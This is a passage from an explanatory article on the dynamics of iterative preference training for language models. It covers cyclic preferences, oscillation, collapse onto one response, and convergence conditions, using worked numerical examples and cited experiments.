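The running example shows how this loop can change the winner. The table starts from an equal mix, with η = 10. All responses come from the current model (λ = 1), and the reference model stays fixed (α = 0).

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
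| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 37% | 60% | 3% |
| 2 | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| 3 | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Long run | 64% | 31% | 6% |

B leads after the first round, as before, but the trained model then almost stops writing C. B loses its easy wins against C, and A takes the lead in round 2. If the developer had kept sampling from the original equal mix (λ = 0), B would have stayed at 60% in every later round. If the reference model had also followed the current one completely (α = 1), A's share would have approached 100%, which is the Nash solution.

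### Wider gaps after one round

The earlier example of X, Y and Z showed sampling changing the gaps between responses but not their order. Chen and colleagues prove that sampling more of the preferred responses widens the learned gap between responses i and j under three conditions:

- Preferences are strongly transitive.
- The change in sampling favours higher-ranked responses, so that each response's share rises by at least as much as that of the response ranked below it.
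- The advantage of i over j is concentrated near the top of the ranking. Averaged over the top m opponents, for every m, it must be at least as large as its average over all opponents.

X, Y and Z have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −4, and X and Y meet the third condition. X's win probability is 23 percentage points higher than Y's when the opponent is X or Y, but only 1 point higher when the opponent is Z.

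For a larger example, suppose 1,000 responses have Bradley-Terry preferences, with five scoring at least 0 and the rest −6 or lower. If the five scores are all at least 0.06 apart, the third condition holds for any two of those responses. A better model samples these five more often, which widens the gaps between them in the next round.

### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose response 1 usually beats 2, 2 usually beats 3, and 3 usually beats 1, each with probability 0.5 + a. If the model writes response 1 too often, many of the sampled opponents are response 1, so response 3 wins more often and training favours it. As response 3 becomes more common, response 2 starts to win more often, and as response 2 becomes more common, response 1 does again.

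If the fixed source and the original reference model both write the three responses equally often, an equal mix is a balanced outcome. Chen and colleagues prove that the loop circles around this balance without settling when

α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1

Near the balance, each round keeps a fraction α of any departure from it. The new comparisons add a push towards the next response in the cycle, ηλa/√3 times as large as the departure and at right angles to it. The departure therefore grows if α² + (ηλa)²/3 exceeds 1.

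With α = 0.5, a = 0.3 and λ = 1, the limit is η = 5. At η = 4, a small departure from the balance shrinks by about 15% per round, while at η = 8 it grows by about 47%. Drawing half the responses from the fixed source (λ = 0.5) raises the limit to 10. With α = 1, the balance is unstable for any positive η and λ.

### Concentration on one response

Under strongly transitive preferences, the ranking of responses is stable, but the model's responses can become less varied. Suppose the best response's average-win score is 0.05 higher than the runner-up's, and η = 10. If a fixed reference model produces both equally often, training makes the best response e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as the runner-up.

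If the difference in average-win scores stays the same and the reference model follows with α = 0.9, each round keeps 90% of the existing gap on a logarithmic scale and adds 0.5. The gap approaches 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, which makes the best response 148 times as likely. With α = 1, the gap grows by 0.5 every round without limit.

Chen and colleagues prove that with α = 1 the top response's probability approaches 100%, provided each response does strictly better than the next one against at least one opponent. For α and λ below 1, its probability eventually reaches at least

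1 − 1/(eˢ − 1), where s = ηλδ / [2(1 − α)]

Here δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest gap between consecutively ranked responses in average-win score against the fixed source. If that gap is 0.1, with η = 20, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, then s = 2.5 and the model eventually writes the top response at least 91% of the time.

Kim and colleagues identify the same compounding in REBEL, a method that trains on differences in reward and penalises each new model for moving away from the previous one. REBEL's AlpacaEval 2 score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrects for the gains from earlier rounds kept improving and reached 44.1%. The difference is small but in the direction the theory predicts.

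Lanchantin's experiments also showed signs of lost variety. During online training on mathematics, the model's choice of next word became much more predictable, while chat training had a weaker effect. Adding a reward for variety to the objective didn't reliably keep variety stable.

### When the loop settles

Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single mix from any starting model, whatever the preferences:

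α + (ηλ/2) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1

The last factor is the spectral norm of the matrix formed by subtracting one half from each preference probability. This norm is the most the matrix can stretch any vector, and it tends to be larger when preferences are stronger. The condition is easier to meet with smaller updates, a larger share of responses from a fixed source, and a reference model that stays close to the original.

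The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the three-response cycle with a = 0.3, α = 0.5 and λ = 1, it guarantees convergence only when η is below 1.9, while the instability proved above begins at 5. In the running example with α = 0 and λ = 1, it guarantees convergence only below η = 4.2, yet the loop settled at η = 10. The norm can also grow with the number of responses, so the condition is more useful for deciding which way to adjust a setting than for calculating a safe value for a real language model. Convergence also does not guarantee variety, because the loop can settle on a model that nearly always gives one response.

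To test the theory on less artificial preferences, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored individual responses on several attributes. They took four responses to a prompt and, for each pair, picked an attribute at random and converted the score difference into a preference probability with the logistic function. This produced 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They ran the loop for 3,000 rounds in each case, starting from an equal mix. On average, raising α or the product ηλ made the oscillations larger in the cyclic cases and the final model less varied in the transitive ones.

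These simulations show that the failures aren't confined to matrices designed for a proof. They don't show how often real annotators' preferences are cyclic, because judging each pair on a randomly chosen attribute can create a cycle that no annotator would produce. The researchers also didn't retrain a language model. Their loop updated four probabilities by formula, whereas a real model can write new responses each round, and updating its weights for one response can change the probabilities of others.

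The advice to keep the reference model fixed may not always hold in real training. In Lanchantin's mathematics experiments, a fixed reference model increased the risk that response lengths would collapse and performance would fall. Developers can watch for such problems by tracking the length and variety of responses in every round. They should also measure win rates against a fixed anchor as well as the previous model, because when preferences are cyclic, each new model can beat the one before it without any lasting improvement.
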